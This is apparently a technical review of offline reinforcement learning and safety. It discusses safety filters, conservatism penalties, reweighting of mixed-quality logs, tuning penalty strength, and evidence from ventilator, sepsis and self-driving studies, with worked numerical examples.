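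The filtered policy is a cloned policy with a safety filter added. Imitating the log made about half the episodes safe, and the filter accounts for the rest of the improvement. About 1 episode in 58 was still unsafe with the learned dynamics, compared with about 1 in 200 with the true dynamics. Much of the remaining risk therefore seems to come from errors in predicting the vehicle's motion. Tayal and colleagues warn that the learned barrier is not a verified certificate and that they did not train it against worst-case disturbances.

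Tabbara and Sibai (2025) note in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* that a filter, by changing a policy's actions, can itself take the system to states missing from the filter's training data. Their method, which borrows from conservative Q-learning, samples random actions from each safe logged state, predicts where they lead, and lowers the barrier function B there, so the filter is less likely to treat unfamiliar states as safe.

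The experiments compared this conservative filter with an ordinary learned one and with an earlier design, iDBF. iDBF treats logged states as safe and any state that an unlikely action would reach as unsafe. All three filters correct the same kind of cloned policy. One task is navigation from images, and in the other two a robot must stay under a speed limit.

| Measure | Clone alone | Ordinary filter | iDBF | Conservative filter |
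|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: runs with a collision | 36% | 6% | 14% | 0% |
| Navigation: runs reaching the goal | 98% | 68% | 96% | 86% |
| Swimmer: normalized cost | 2.26 | 5.05 | 3.80 | 0.94 |
| Hopper: normalized cost | 0.19 | 0.23 | 4.71 | 0.09 |

The iDBF results are directly relevant to the claim that familiar states are safe, because this filter aims only to keep the robot in states the log covers. It raised the cost on both speed-limit tasks, and on the hopper the cost went from well under the limit to almost five times the limit. Poor tuning may explain some of the increase, since Tabbara and Sibai found iDBF very sensitive to its threshold for what counts as an unlikely action. The ordinary filter, which learned from states labeled safe or unsafe, more than doubled the swimmer's cost. Tabbara and Sibai suspect that the swimmer drifts further from its log than the hopper does.

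The conservative filter combines the labels with caution about unfamiliar states, and it had the best safety results in all three tasks. The evidence is still limited, since zero collisions in 50 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 6%. When the filter corrected policies from BCQ-Lagrangian instead of cloned policies, the cost stayed above the limit on both robots, at 1.40 and 1.16. Tabbara and Sibai offer no formal guarantee and tested the filter only in simulation.

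### From one log to new surroundings

In the cases so far, the environment has stayed the same and the policy has only reached states that the log doesn't contain. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024), Park, Frans and colleagues examine how much of offline learning's trouble comes from this alone. They measure the squared distance between a policy's actions and a near-optimal expert's on three sets of states: the training log, held-out records from the same log, and the states the policy visits when it runs.

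Park and colleagues trained agents with implicit Q-learning on six tasks, then let them continue learning by acting. In many of the tasks, the extra practice reduced the error on visited states but left the errors on the log and on held-out records flat. The error on visited states also predicted performance best. They conclude that current methods may already learn about as good a policy as possible within the log, and that performance often depends on how the policy generalizes outside it. By this account, a closeness constraint acts within the log, where little improvement remains possible.

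Park and colleagues suggest two remedies, and both raise safety concerns. One is to collect logs with wide coverage, even if the logged actions are worse. In their experiments, data from experts with added noise generally produced better policies than cleaner data. For a car, this means recording swerves and near misses, which also brings them into the support. Li and colleagues advise the opposite for anyone who trusts the log more than the reward. The other remedy adjusts each action, while the policy is running, in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. This improved returns on many of eight tasks. But if the critic wrongly favors pulling out at the blind bend, the adjustment moves the car toward the oncoming lane. Park and colleagues measured only returns, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

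A new environment is a harder test because the log contains no data from it. Mediratta and colleagues studied this in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and found that popular offline algorithms did no better than plain cloning, according to *Generalization in offline RL* by Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026). Weltevrede and colleagues dispute a common explanation, that pessimism makes policies too conservative to generalize. They argue that generalization depends on whether the pessimism has the right shape.

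A driver should follow a tractor the same way whether the road runs north or south. But if the log contains many northbound trips and few southbound ones, a pessimistic learner will lower its value estimates more on southbound roads. Its caution then depends on something irrelevant, and a network can carry that pattern over to roads it has never seen. Weltevrede and colleagues call pessimism symmetric if it treats equivalent states alike.

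Researchers have proved that, for an idealized network of infinite width, symmetric pessimism can be arbitrarily large without harming performance in new environments. The proof assumes that the pessimistic values still rank the right actions first in the training environments, and by a wide enough margin. They also constructed cases in which far milder but asymmetric pessimism is certain to fail in new environments.

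An experiment with ordinary networks tested this on a simulated two-jointed arm that must bring its hand to a central target. The arm's shoulder sits at one of four points on a circle during training and anywhere on the circle in the test. Returns go up to about 1, and the amount of pessimism is the largest gap between the true value and the lowered estimate.

| Amount of pessimism | Symmetric: return in new positions | Asymmetric: return in new positions |
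|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

At the highest level, the asymmetric version also failed in training, with a return of 0.51, so poor transfer does not fully explain that entry. The middle rows are better evidence because both versions completely solved the training positions there.

In this experiment, Weltevrede and colleagues supplied the pessimistic values themselves. A real offline learner learns its pessimistic values from the log, and the log's gaps are rarely symmetric. In a second experiment, implicit Q-learning trained on expert data from only one shoulder position earned 0.49 across the circle. With copies of the data rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, it earned 0.94. Adding a loss that makes the policy respond alike to a state and its rotated copy raised this to 0.98. On poor data, the three figures were 0.32,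 0.61 and 0.85.

So caution from a narrow log did not carry over by itself, and someone had to specify which situations were equivalent. A wrong specification could be dangerous. The rules of driving are the same whether a car heads north or east, but they change if left and right are swapped, so a policy trained on mirror images of its log would learn to drive on the wrong side of the road. The evidence also comes from one small task with an exact symmetry, and it measures return, not violations.

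In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) ran eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on a simulator of diabetes treatment covering three types of diabetes and three age groups. Policies that met their safety constraints in training frequently violated them on new patients. The algorithms they name, such as PPO-Lag and CPO, learn by acting, so those policies had trained in the states that their own decisions led to. Their violations therefore occurred even without the problem of drifting into states missing from a fixed log.

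Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, which uses learned models of the patient's response to block unsafe doses during treatment. For PPO-Lag and CPO, the shield raised the time patients spent in the healthy glucose range by 13% to 14%. As with the ground vehicle's filter, the protection depends on how well the models predict the response of the patient being treated.

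## What conservatism costs when the log is poor or mixed

A closeness penalty keeps a policy near the behavior in the log, even if most of that behavior is bad. Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Uniform Sampling* that real logs often hold far more weak behavior than good, because good records cost more to collect. Their example is a driving log with many average drivers and a few very good ones. A weaker penalty lets the policy improve on the behavior in such a log, but it also lets errors in the value estimates affect the policy more.

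### When weak trips dominate

A log of 1,000 trips might contain 100 by a skilled driver, each with a return of 100, and 900 by a hesitant driver, each with a return of 10. The average return is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. A perfect clone also averages 19, because it drives like the skilled driver on only one trip in ten.

Suppose a learner chooses the skilled or the hesitant style once per trip, and its value estimates are exact. Under a KL penalty with weight α, the best policy multiplies the odds of the skilled style, which are 1 to 9 in the log, by exp(90/α). The last two columns repeat the calculation after weighting each skilled trip by 5 and each hesitant trip by 5/9, so that both drivers count equally.

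| Penalty weight α | Skilled style, log as recorded | Return | Skilled style, reweighted log | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cloning | 10% | 19 | 50% | 55 |
| 300 | 13.0% | 21.7 | 57.4% | 61.7 |
| 100 | 21.5% | 29.3 | 71.1% | 74.0 |
| 30 | 69.1% | 72.2 | 95.3% | 95.7 |

With α at 300, the learner has learned that one style earns ten times as much as the other, yet it chooses the better style on only 13% of trips. Reweighting raises the average return of the behavior that the penalty keeps the learner close to from 19 to 55, so the same penalty limits the learner less.

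Hong and colleagues use positive-sided variance to measure how much a log could gain from reweighting. This is the average squared distance from the mean return over all trips, with trips below the mean counted as zero. It is 656 for this log and 73 for a log with the proportions reversed, although the ordinary variance is 729 for both.

### Reweighting the records

Two simple methods weight whole trips. Percentage filtering keeps only the trips with the highest returns. Advantage weighting draws records in proportion to exp((G − V)/η), where G is the trip's return, V is the estimated value of its starting state, and η sets how strongly returns count. If all trips start in the same state, an η of about 41 gives the two drivers equal weight.

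Hong and colleagues' method, density-ratio weighting, learns a weight for each record. It maximizes the weighted average reward under a penalty that makes the weight of each state match the weight of the records leading into it. Without this penalty, the method could put all the weight on a car's arrival and none on the drive there. A KL term keeps the weights from concentrating on a few rare records.

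"Beyond Uniform Sampling" tests learned weights that make training draw more often on the good data in a log. The tests used 72 logs from simulated robots, in which good trajectories made up 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the data and the rest came from random behavior. The weights were added to CQL, implicit Q-learning and TD3+BC, and overall they beat uniform sampling. When all trajectories began in similar states, the learned weights did no better than advantage weighting unless the two were combined. When trajectories began in many different states, the learned weights beat every other method tested. A poor policy can earn a high return by starting near the goal, so weighting by return partly favors trajectories with easy starting states.

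Reweighting also weakens some protections. Value estimates rest on less data, because with equal weight on the two drivers, the 1,000 trips carry about as much statistical information as 360 equally weighted ones, and filtering out the hesitant driver leaves only 100. The closeness penalty is also weaker in states with low weights. If only the hesitant driver ever recovered from a skid, the reweighted log puts little constraint on what the car does in one. Hong and colleagues got better results by weighting the value term as well as the closeness term. They suspect that when only the closeness term is weighted, the policy exploits out-of-distribution actions in low-weight states.

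The weights also depend on the reward. If the return counts only metres covered, a trip with a lucky overtake on a blind bend scores higher than a careful one, and reweighting pulls the policy toward the risky trip. Reweighting also cannot add behavior that the log lacks, so OASIS uses cost labels to help generate new records. Hong and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee and measured only returns.

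### One strength for every state

A log can also be good in some places and poor in others. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a red light, where nearly all drivers stop, with a motorway entrance, where some merge quickly and safely while many hesitate or merge dangerously. A policy should copy the drivers closely at the light and depart from most of them at the entrance, but most methods apply the same penalty weight in both places.

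Suppose that drivers in a log run the red light on 0.1% of visits and merge well on 10%. In both places the value estimate favors the rarer action by 5, which is correct for merging and wrong for the light. A KL penalty then gives:

| Penalty weight α | Runs the red light | Merges well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.7% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 12.9% | 94.3% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 57.5% |
| 5 | 0.27% | 23.2% |
| The log | 0.1% | 10% |

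No row is acceptable in both columns. A designer would want an α of about 1 at the entrance and 5 or more at the light.

Singh and colleagues built a maze in which the logged behavior always moves toward the goal in narrow corridors and mostly moves away from it in wide rooms. CQL and a method that clones actions weighted by their advantage both failed to reach the goal, even after tuning with live trials. With strong penalties, the policies wandered in the rooms as the logged behavior did, and with weak penalties they hit the corridor walls.

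### The theorem on uneven logs

Singh and colleagues also derive a limit on what such a penalty can achieve. They first measure how unevenly a policy departs from the log:

C = average over pairs of visited states of (√(D(s₁)/μ(s₁)) − √(D(s₂)/μ(s₂)))²

D(s) is the policy's divergence from the behavior policy in state s, and μ(s) is the share of the log's records in that state. With high probability, the improvement over the behavior policy is at most the largest value of h(α)/(1 − γ)² among the penalty weights α that satisfy

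k · √C / ((1 − γ)² · N) − α · (average D) / (1 − γ) ≤ ζ

Here N is the number of records, k combines constants and a logarithm of the problem's size, and ζ is the loss of return, relative to the behavior policy, that the designer will tolerate. The function h falls as α rises. A large C therefore requires a large α to keep the possible loss within ζ, and a large α leaves little room for improvement.

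The policy can safely depart further from the log where there are more records to correct its estimates. Suppose a car spends half its time on open road, which supplies 90% of the records, and half at bends, which supply 10%. If the policy departs from the log by 0.5 in both places, C is about 1.1. If it departs by 0.9 on the open road and 0.1 at the bends, the average departure is still 0.5, but C is zero and every α satisfies the condition.

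The theorem is limited because it assumes the best α, which Singh and colleagues say is not feasible to choose in practice, and because ζ measures lost return, not harm.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) adapts the theorem to logs that cover some states far better than others, and tests CQL in a grid of four rooms. The log has many poor moves in the first room and a few nearly perfect ones in the last. With α = 5 the policy left the first room but failed in the last, while with α = 20 it could handle the last room but failed in the first. In a harder maze with a simulated four-legged robot, CQL's score fell from about 60 to 20 as the log became more uneven.

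Reweighting can also make CQL worse, as Jiang and colleagues found when they sampled records with large value errors more often. They suspect that this resampling keeps changing the behavior that the penalty uses as its reference. Their own method leaves the penalty unchanged and gives the networks an extra input, the average of the ten most similar states in a larger dataset. It held up better as the logs became more uneven, but it too failed on the most uneven ones.

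The advice to constrain the policy most in rarely recorded states assumes that experts produced the rare records. In a driving log, rare states also include near misses, and a tight constraint there makes the policy copy the driver's mistakes.

### Constraining only the support

Singh and colleagues' remedy, ReDS, changes which values CQL lowers. Standard CQL raises the values of common logged actions, whether they are good or bad. ReDS therefore applies half of the lowering to a second distribution, trained to find actions that are frequent in the log but have low estimated value. This offsets the boost to common bad actions, so the policy can concentrate on the better logged ones. Where the log shows only one way to act, the ordinary constraint remains.

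The table gives scores out of 100 for the ant mazes, which use a four-legged robot, and success rates in percent for the robot arm. The spread is the standard deviation, across states, of a CQL policy's divergence from the log, so a higher spread means a more uneven log. Spreads are comparable only within each type of task.

| Task | Spread | CQL | ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium ant maze, uneven noise | 18 | 55 | 73 |
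| Medium ant maze, regional bias | 9 | 73 | 74 |
| Large ant maze, uneven noise | 18 | 42 | 53 |
| Large ant maze, regional bias | 9 | 50 | 45 |
| Arm: pick and place | 48.7 | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| Arm: sorting, easy | 7.9 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Arm: sorting, hard | 59.6 | 6.1 | 23.1 |

ReDS helped only on the more uneven logs, as the theorem suggests. Singh and colleagues think a uniform constraint is good enough on the standard benchmark mazes, where the spread is about 2. That would explain why earlier comparisons found no benefit from support constraints. BEAR and another support-based method, EDAC, scored zero in all four ant mazes, so how a method enforces the support matters a lot.

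A support constraint does not protect against dangerous actions just because they are rare in the log. Since a few drivers in the example ran the red light, a pure support constraint would let the car run it every time if doing so had the highest estimated value.

ReDS has a different weakness, because its second distribution favors actions with low estimated reward. At the blind bend behind the tractor, that action is dropping back. With α and the temperature both at 1, the second distribution puts 41% of its weight on dropping back, about twice the driver's 20%. After one update, tailgating leads dropping back by 1.65, compared with 1.01 under standard CQL.

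### Refining the reference policy

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested how much a learned policy's performance depends on the reference policy in the penalty in *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They cloned the top, median and bottom 5% of trajectories in four robot logs, then trained the same learner to stay close to each clone. Each learned policy matched or beat its clone, but on every log the policy trained with the top clone beat the one trained with the bottom clone.

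Their method, conservative policy iteration, finds a better reference automatically. It starts from the behavior policy, takes one KL-penalized improvement step, uses the result as the new reference, and repeats. As under any exact KL penalty, actions that the behavior policy never takes keep zero probability. For problems small enough to tabulate, Hu and colleagues prove convergence to the best policy within the log's support. After t rounds the remaining gap is at most

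(1/(1 − γ)²) · √(2 · ln(number of actions) / t)

With γ = 0.9 and four actions, this bound drops below 1 only after about 27,700 rounds, though their gridworld policies converged in practice.

Small policy changes accumulate over repeated rounds, as they do under the per-update limits in language-model training. If the value estimates stay the same, t rounds with penalty weight α give the same policy as a single round with weight α/t, so over many rounds only the log's support limits how far the policy can move. In the log with two drivers, ten rounds at α = 300 raise the return from 21.7 to 72.2, the same as a single round at α = 30. At the blind bend, the policy pulls out 1.5% of the time after one round at α = 10 and 38.7% of the time after ten.

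Even that limit does not hold with neural networks. Hu and colleagues found that the method performed poorly without a second penalty for leaving the original behavior policy, because approximate updates drift outside the support. With both penalties, it scored 101.7 against TD3+BC's 60.9 on the hopper's medium-replay log, and 82.4 against 3.0 in a medium ant maze. The gap was small on the hopper's expert log, 112.2 against 107.8.

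A variant trains two policies and keeps one close to the other, using whichever has the higher estimated value as the reference. It scored slightly better overall, but a policy can now become the reference because its value was overestimated.

### Separating harmful from useful departures

The other remedies keep the policy to actions like the logged ones. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, allow some actions outside the log. Their method, DOSER, trains two diffusion models on the log, one for actions and one for states, plus a network that predicts the next state. For each action the policy proposes, it then works as follows:

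1. Add noise to the action and let the action model restore it. If the restored action is too far from the original, the action counts as out-of-distribution.
2. Predict the next state, and check in the same way whether that state is familiar.
3. Compare its value with that of the state that would follow the best of ten actions drawn from the action model.
4. If the predicted state is unfamiliar or worth less, pull the action's value toward the lowest possible return. Otherwise, raise its value by a bonus based on the difference.

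DOSER averaged 93.2 on nine robot logs, compared with 77.6 for CQL, 75.3 for TD3+BC and 93.0 for A2PR, the best of the earlier methods on those logs. A version of DOSER that penalized all out-of-distribution actions alike averaged 91.6, so most of DOSER's lead over CQL and TD3+BC comes from its diffusion-based detection. Treating out-of-distribution actions selectively adds less than two points. It helped most on a HalfCheetah log of mixed quality, where it raised the score from 58.8 to 63.0.

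DOSER replaces general caution about untried actions with a prediction of the state each action leads to. Suppose no driver in the log overtook at the blind bend. If one decision covers a tenth of a second, the predicted next state has the car partly across the centre line, which is unfamiliar, so DOSER penalizes the action. If one decision covers the whole maneuver, the predicted state is open road ahead of the tractor. That state is familiar and has a higher value than staying behind the tractor, so the action earns a bonus. But the prediction network was not trained on any such overtakes, so it can miss an oncoming truck. Wang and colleagues name the accuracy of this network as a main limitation, and they measured return, not violations.

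### Choosing the strength

Each of these methods has at least one constraint strength to set, and some have several. Weak constraints tend to score better on benchmarks. *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that weaker regularization generally scored higher, but a very weak setting lowered the score on the walker's medium log. The best-scoring strength can therefore be close to the point where learning breaks down.

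Singh and colleagues picked the training checkpoints for their comparison by running policies live, because they knew of no effective way to choose from the log alone. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a road, testing the four penalty weights from the red-light example at 1,000 red lights each would produce about 1,100 violations, while the logged drivers would commit about four at the same number of lights. To show with 95% confidence that any one setting causes an accident on fewer than one trip in 1,000, the designer needs about 3,000 accident-free trips with that setting.

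*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to make such trials efficient. Given several policies trained offline under different settings and a fixed budget of live interaction, it looks for the best policy that further training can reach. Its objective is simple regret, which measures how far the finally chosen policy falls short of the best available one and does not count accidents during the trials.

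Choosing a policy from the log avoids the trials but depends on value estimates. The simplest rule is to keep the policy with the highest critic estimate. If a truck comes on one overtake in ten at the blind bend and a collision is worth −200, the true value of pulling out is 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 200 = −11.9, not 9.

| Penalty weight α | Critic's estimate of the policy | True value of the policy |
|---|---|---|
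| 0.3 | 9.00 | −11.9 |
| 1 | 6.50 | −1.60 |
| 3 | 5.01 | 4.19 |
| 10 | 4.88 | 4.56 |
| Clone of the driver | 4.84 | 4.63 |

The critic ranks the policies in exactly the wrong order and would choose the one that pulls out nearly every time. At this level of traffic, ten overtakes in a row would all be clear 35% of the time. Holding out part of the log for validation would not help, since all ten recorded overtakes were clear.

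*From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of how long buses should wait at stops, trains policies with different settings on records of buses running without controlled waiting times, and compares them by the critic's average value in the last round of training. Some settings produced policies with very low actual returns, so the choice of setting matters in that task.

Off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's return from the log, is a more careful alternative, but *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that these estimators have their own settings, which researchers usually tune with live trials. The paper's method, TOReL, selects settings using only the log. The settings it chose earned high actual returns across several learners and logs. A competing method that tunes with live trials needed a lot of interaction to find such settings reliably, and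 on the walker it did not catch up within its budget. These results are encouraging about return, but a setting that earns a high average return can still cause rare accidents.

Hu and colleagues recommend a stronger penalty for logs of high quality and low variety. Wang and colleagues also found that the penalty should be larger for narrow logs than for varied ones. *Offline Behavioral Data Selection* (2025), which picks subsets of a log for cloning, found that the best selection strength differs between logs, and it recommends stronger selection when the behavior is poor. Following this advice requires knowing how good the log is, and these papers judge quality by reward. By that standard, the log of a fast driver who tailgates counts as good and calls for a strong penalty.

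Theory can guide the choice of penalty weight, but the resulting weight may be too large to be useful. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) proves a guarantee with a factor that can grow exponentially with the length of the task. One way to control this factor is to increase the penalty weight with the square of the length, so a task ten times as long needs a penalty 100 times as strong. A policy trained under such a strong penalty barely differs from the reference policy, which may already meet the accuracy target without any learning from the log.

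## Evidence from hospital and driving records

A mechanical ventilator breathes for patients whose lungs are failing, and badly chosen settings can injure the lungs further. Intensive-care doctors adjust the settings many times during a patient's stay and hospitals record the changes, so researchers often use ventilation to test offline learning on real decisions. The records include deaths and poor choices, but nobody has marked which decisions did harm.

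### DeepVent and the ventilator settings of one hospital

Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy called DeepVent on MIMIC-III, a public database of 61,532 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. They took the first 72 hours of each patient's ventilation and cut them into four-hour windows. In each window, the policy sees 36 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and chooses one of seven levels for each of three settings:

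- tidal volume, the amount of air per breath, adjusted for ideal body weight;
- PEEP, the pressure left in the lungs at the end of a breath;
- FiO2, the share of oxygen in the air.

The reward is +1 at the end if the patient is alive after 90 days and −1 if not. One version adds a small reward at each step based on the change in APACHE II, a score of illness severity. (The printed formula rewards a rising score, which means a sicker patient, so it is probably a misprint.) Kondrup and colleagues trained a policy with conservative Q-learning and compared it with cloning, with the physicians, and with DDQN, the same kind of Q-learning without the conservative penalty.

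| Policy | Average return |
|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.502 |
| Behavior cloning | 0.572 |
| DeepVent, survival reward only | 0.729 |
| DeepVent, with the severity reward | 0.743 |

The physicians' figure comes from their patients' recorded outcomes. The other three are estimates from fitted Q evaluation (FQE), which trains a new value network on the logged data to predict how well a fixed policy would perform.

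DeepVent and DDQN differed most clearly in the ventilator settings they chose. Doctors usually start PEEP at about 5 cmH2O, and the recommended tidal volume is usually 4 to 8 ml/kg. DeepVent mostly chose PEEP between 0 and 5 cmH2O and tidal volumes between 5 and 7.5 ml/kg. DDQN's PEEP choices ranged up to 15 cmH2O, a level physicians rarely used, and it often chose tidal volumes above 15 ml/kg, which clinical studies link to lung injury and death. DDQN's value estimates also exceeded 1, the highest possible return, and the excess was larger for unusual patients. DeepVent's estimates stayed below 1, and its settings barely changed for those patients.

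Kondrup and colleagues present the settings only as histograms. They don't give the percentage of decisions within the safe ranges for any policy, so this comparison with physicians is visual.

### Whether closeness or the reward kept the settings safe

DeepVent can't have learned the safe ranges directly from its reward, which contains no term for tidal volume or PEEP. Kondrup and colleagues also removed oxygen and breathing rate from the severity score to avoid favoring particular settings. Adding that score raised the estimated return by only 0.014. DDQN differs mainly in lacking the conservative penalty, so the likelier cause of the moderate settings is the penalty, which defines normal settings by what the physicians chose.

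DeepVent's discount factor of 0.75 supports the same conclusion. A full 72-hour episode has 18 decisions, so at the first one the survival reward is discounted to 0.75^17, or about 0.75%, of its value. The difference in value between certain survival and certain death is then about 0.015. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty lowers a setting's value by 0.1 if the setting appears half as often in the log as in the penalty's comparison distribution. Early in a long episode, the physicians' habits therefore probably influence the choice more than survival does.

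A policy can also match the clinicians' histogram without making the same decisions. Suppose that 50 patients with stiff lungs need a PEEP of 12 and 50 others need 5. A policy that swaps the two groups has the same histogram as the clinicians and gives every patient the wrong setting. *IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a milder case in records of 12,572 patients from American and European hospitals. Its policies and the clinicians chose tidal volumes with similar overall distributions, but the policies differed in how typical their choices were for each patient's state. On a score where higher means closer to the log, implicit Q-learning got −11.77 and EDAC, a method that lowers values where its critics disagree, got −167.77.

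Yousuf and colleagues also compared different rewards. When they trained on mortality alone, the learned values had no correlation with how long patients' vital signs stayed within safe ranges (−0.04). Adding a reward for safe ranges hardly helped (0.04), because the mortality reward of ±100 was so much larger. Replacing mortality with days alive and off the ventilator, rewarded at every step, raised the correlation to 0.37. The safe ranges cover the patient's blood gases and heart rate, not the ventilator's settings, but these results give little reason to expect that training on survival alone will produce safe treatment.

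### A filter built from clinicians' choices

ConformalDQN makes the closeness constraint explicit. Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2024), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment*, trained it on 29,270 patients from MIMIC-IV, a later database from the same hospital system, with the same 343 combinations of settings. It works like this:

1. One network estimates the value of each combination, and another estimates how likely clinicians are to choose it.
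2. On 2,927 patients kept out of training, the method finds a probability cutoff that about 85% of the clinicians' actual choices meet.
3. For a new patient, the policy discards every combination below the cutoff and takes the one with the highest estimated value among the rest.

Conformal prediction, the statistical technique behind the cutoff, guarantees that the remaining set contains the clinician's choice at least 85% of the time, averaged over patients like those used for calibration. The guarantee does not cover harm, so the filter, like the threshold version of batch-constrained Q-learning, can keep a dangerous setting because it is common and discard a good one because it is rare.

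The filter also fails to restrict the policy in the states where it matters most. If no combination meets the cutoff, the policy takes the one with the highest estimated value among all 343. This happens when the second network spreads its probability thinly, as it may for an unusual patient. The value estimates come from a DDQN-style critic with no conservative penalty. Eghbali and colleagues don't report how often this happens. Asking a doctor in those cases would be safer.

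ConformalDQN scored 0.639 under fitted Q evaluation (FQE), against 0.581 for conservative Q-learning and 0.491 for physicians. Eghbali and colleagues translate these scores into 90-day survival rates of 83.9%, 81.7% and 74.9%. The gain of nine percentage points over physicians would prevent more than a third of the deaths by changing three ventilator settings, which is hard to believe without a trial. They derived the rates by grouping the physicians' patients by score and calculating the survival rate in each group. High-scoring patients may simply have been healthier, so the conversion can credit a policy with survival that was due to milder illness. Eghbali and colleagues list the frequency of unsafe settings among their measures, but their results, like DeepVent's, show only distributions of settings.

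### When sicker patients get stronger treatment

Doctors give stronger treatment to patients who are worse off, and those patients die more often. A log can then make a helpful treatment look harmful, a problem called confounding. In this invented log of 1,000 patients, a strong ventilator setting helps everyone:

| Patients | Number | Given the strong setting | Survival with the strong setting | Survival with the standard setting |
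|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill | 800 | 80 | 95% | 90% |
| Severely ill | 200 | 160 | 50% | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 240 | 65% | 87% |

If the log records how ill each patient was, a learner can compare the two settings within each row and will choose the strong one. But doctors also consider things the database may not contain, such as how hard a patient is struggling to breathe. A learner trained on only the bottom row gives everyone the standard setting and predicts 87% survival. Actual survival would be 80%, below the doctors' 82%. Giving everyone the strong setting would have saved 86%.

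Pessimism doesn't prevent this mistake, because both settings have plenty of records. Staying close to the logged decisions reduces the harm but doesn't eliminate it. A perfect clone of the doctors' behavior that lacks severity data matches how often they used the strong setting but not their reason for using it. It gives that setting to 24% of patients at random, and 81.4% survive. More records of the same kind wouldn't help either.

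### Learning which treatments to avoid

Even when the log isn't enough to identify the best treatment, it may still be enough to identify treatments that tend to end badly. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) object to keeping a policy close to recorded behavior, because that behavior may be poor. They try to identify treatments that lead to dead-ends, which they define as states from which death is unavoidable whatever doctors do next. These are like the infeasible states of reachability analysis.

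Their method trains two value networks without discounting. In one, the only reward is −1 for death. In the other, it is +1 for recovery. If the first network is exact, its value Q_D(s, a) is minus the lowest probability of death that remains after treatment a, assuming the best possible care from then on. The method then caps how often any policy may choose the treatment:

π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

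A treatment with an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end is capped at 20% or less, however often doctors used it. The cap is much looser when harm is rare. If a truck comes on one overtake in ten at the blind bend and the collision is fatal, the car may still pull out on up to 90% of visits. The rule can also be impossible to satisfy, because if there are 25 treatments and each carries more than a 96% risk, the caps add up to less than 1.

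Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to 19,611 MIMIC-III patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. The 25 treatments combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. On held-out patients, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to non-survivors 24 hours before death, and 0.6% of those given to survivors. If these rates held for all 282 non-survivors and 2,660 survivors in the test set, the method would raise about 34 correct flags and 16 false ones.

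Fatemi and colleagues warn against treating a red flag as a mathematical dead-end, a state from which the patient could not have been saved. The theorem identifies a dead-end by a value of exactly −1, but the red flag in the experiment starts at −0.25 because the networks are imprecise. Training also repeated the last steps of patients who died, to balance the data, so the values aren't literal probabilities.

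Confounding is another problem. Among 151 patients with enough records around their first flag, the estimated values dropped sharply 4 to 8 hours beforehand, just as doctors greatly increased fluids and vasopressors. The treatment may have caused the decline or been a response to it. Fatemi and colleagues point out that survivors and non-survivors had similar severity scores before the flag. This makes a difference between the groups less likely, but the scores reflect only what the hospital recorded. They left the causal question and testing at another hospital to later work.

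### Adding a collision penalty to human driving data

In driving, at least some of the harm is easy to define in advance. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a study from the self-driving company Waymo, used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. Its policy maximizes estimated reward plus a cloning term, much as TD3+BC does. The reward covers only safety. Once the car is within 1 metre of another vehicle, the reward falls at a rate of 1 per metre as the gap closes, and there is a similar penalty near the edge of the road. The policy learns everything else, including how to make progress, from the cloning term.

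The study isn't purely offline, because the policy was trained in a simulator. The simulator computed the car's motion and replayed the other road users from the log, so swerving into a parked car during training caused a simulated collision.

To find the hard cases, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which segments would end in a collision or near miss if an existing planner drove them. The table shows how often each policy hit something or left the road after training on the hardest 10% of segments. Closed-loop imitation (MGAIL) also trains in the simulator, but only to imitate human driving.

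| Policy | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, full test set | Progress relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Safety reward without imitation | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation with safety reward | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest 1% of the test set, the combination of cloning and a safety reward failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation. On the full test set it failed slightly more often, though the difference is within the spread between training runs. The safety reward therefore helped most where human examples were scarce, which fits the view that logs need explicit penalties. With the reward alone and no cloning term, the car swerved and braked abruptly and covered only 71% of the distance.

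The combined policy also drove a shorter distance than the human drivers did. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 of its failures by cause. In 15 of them, the car had strayed from the human driver's logged position and a replayed vehicle ran into it. The same happened in 6 of 40 failures for closed-loop imitation. A real driver might have braked in time, so some of these collisions are faults of the simulator.

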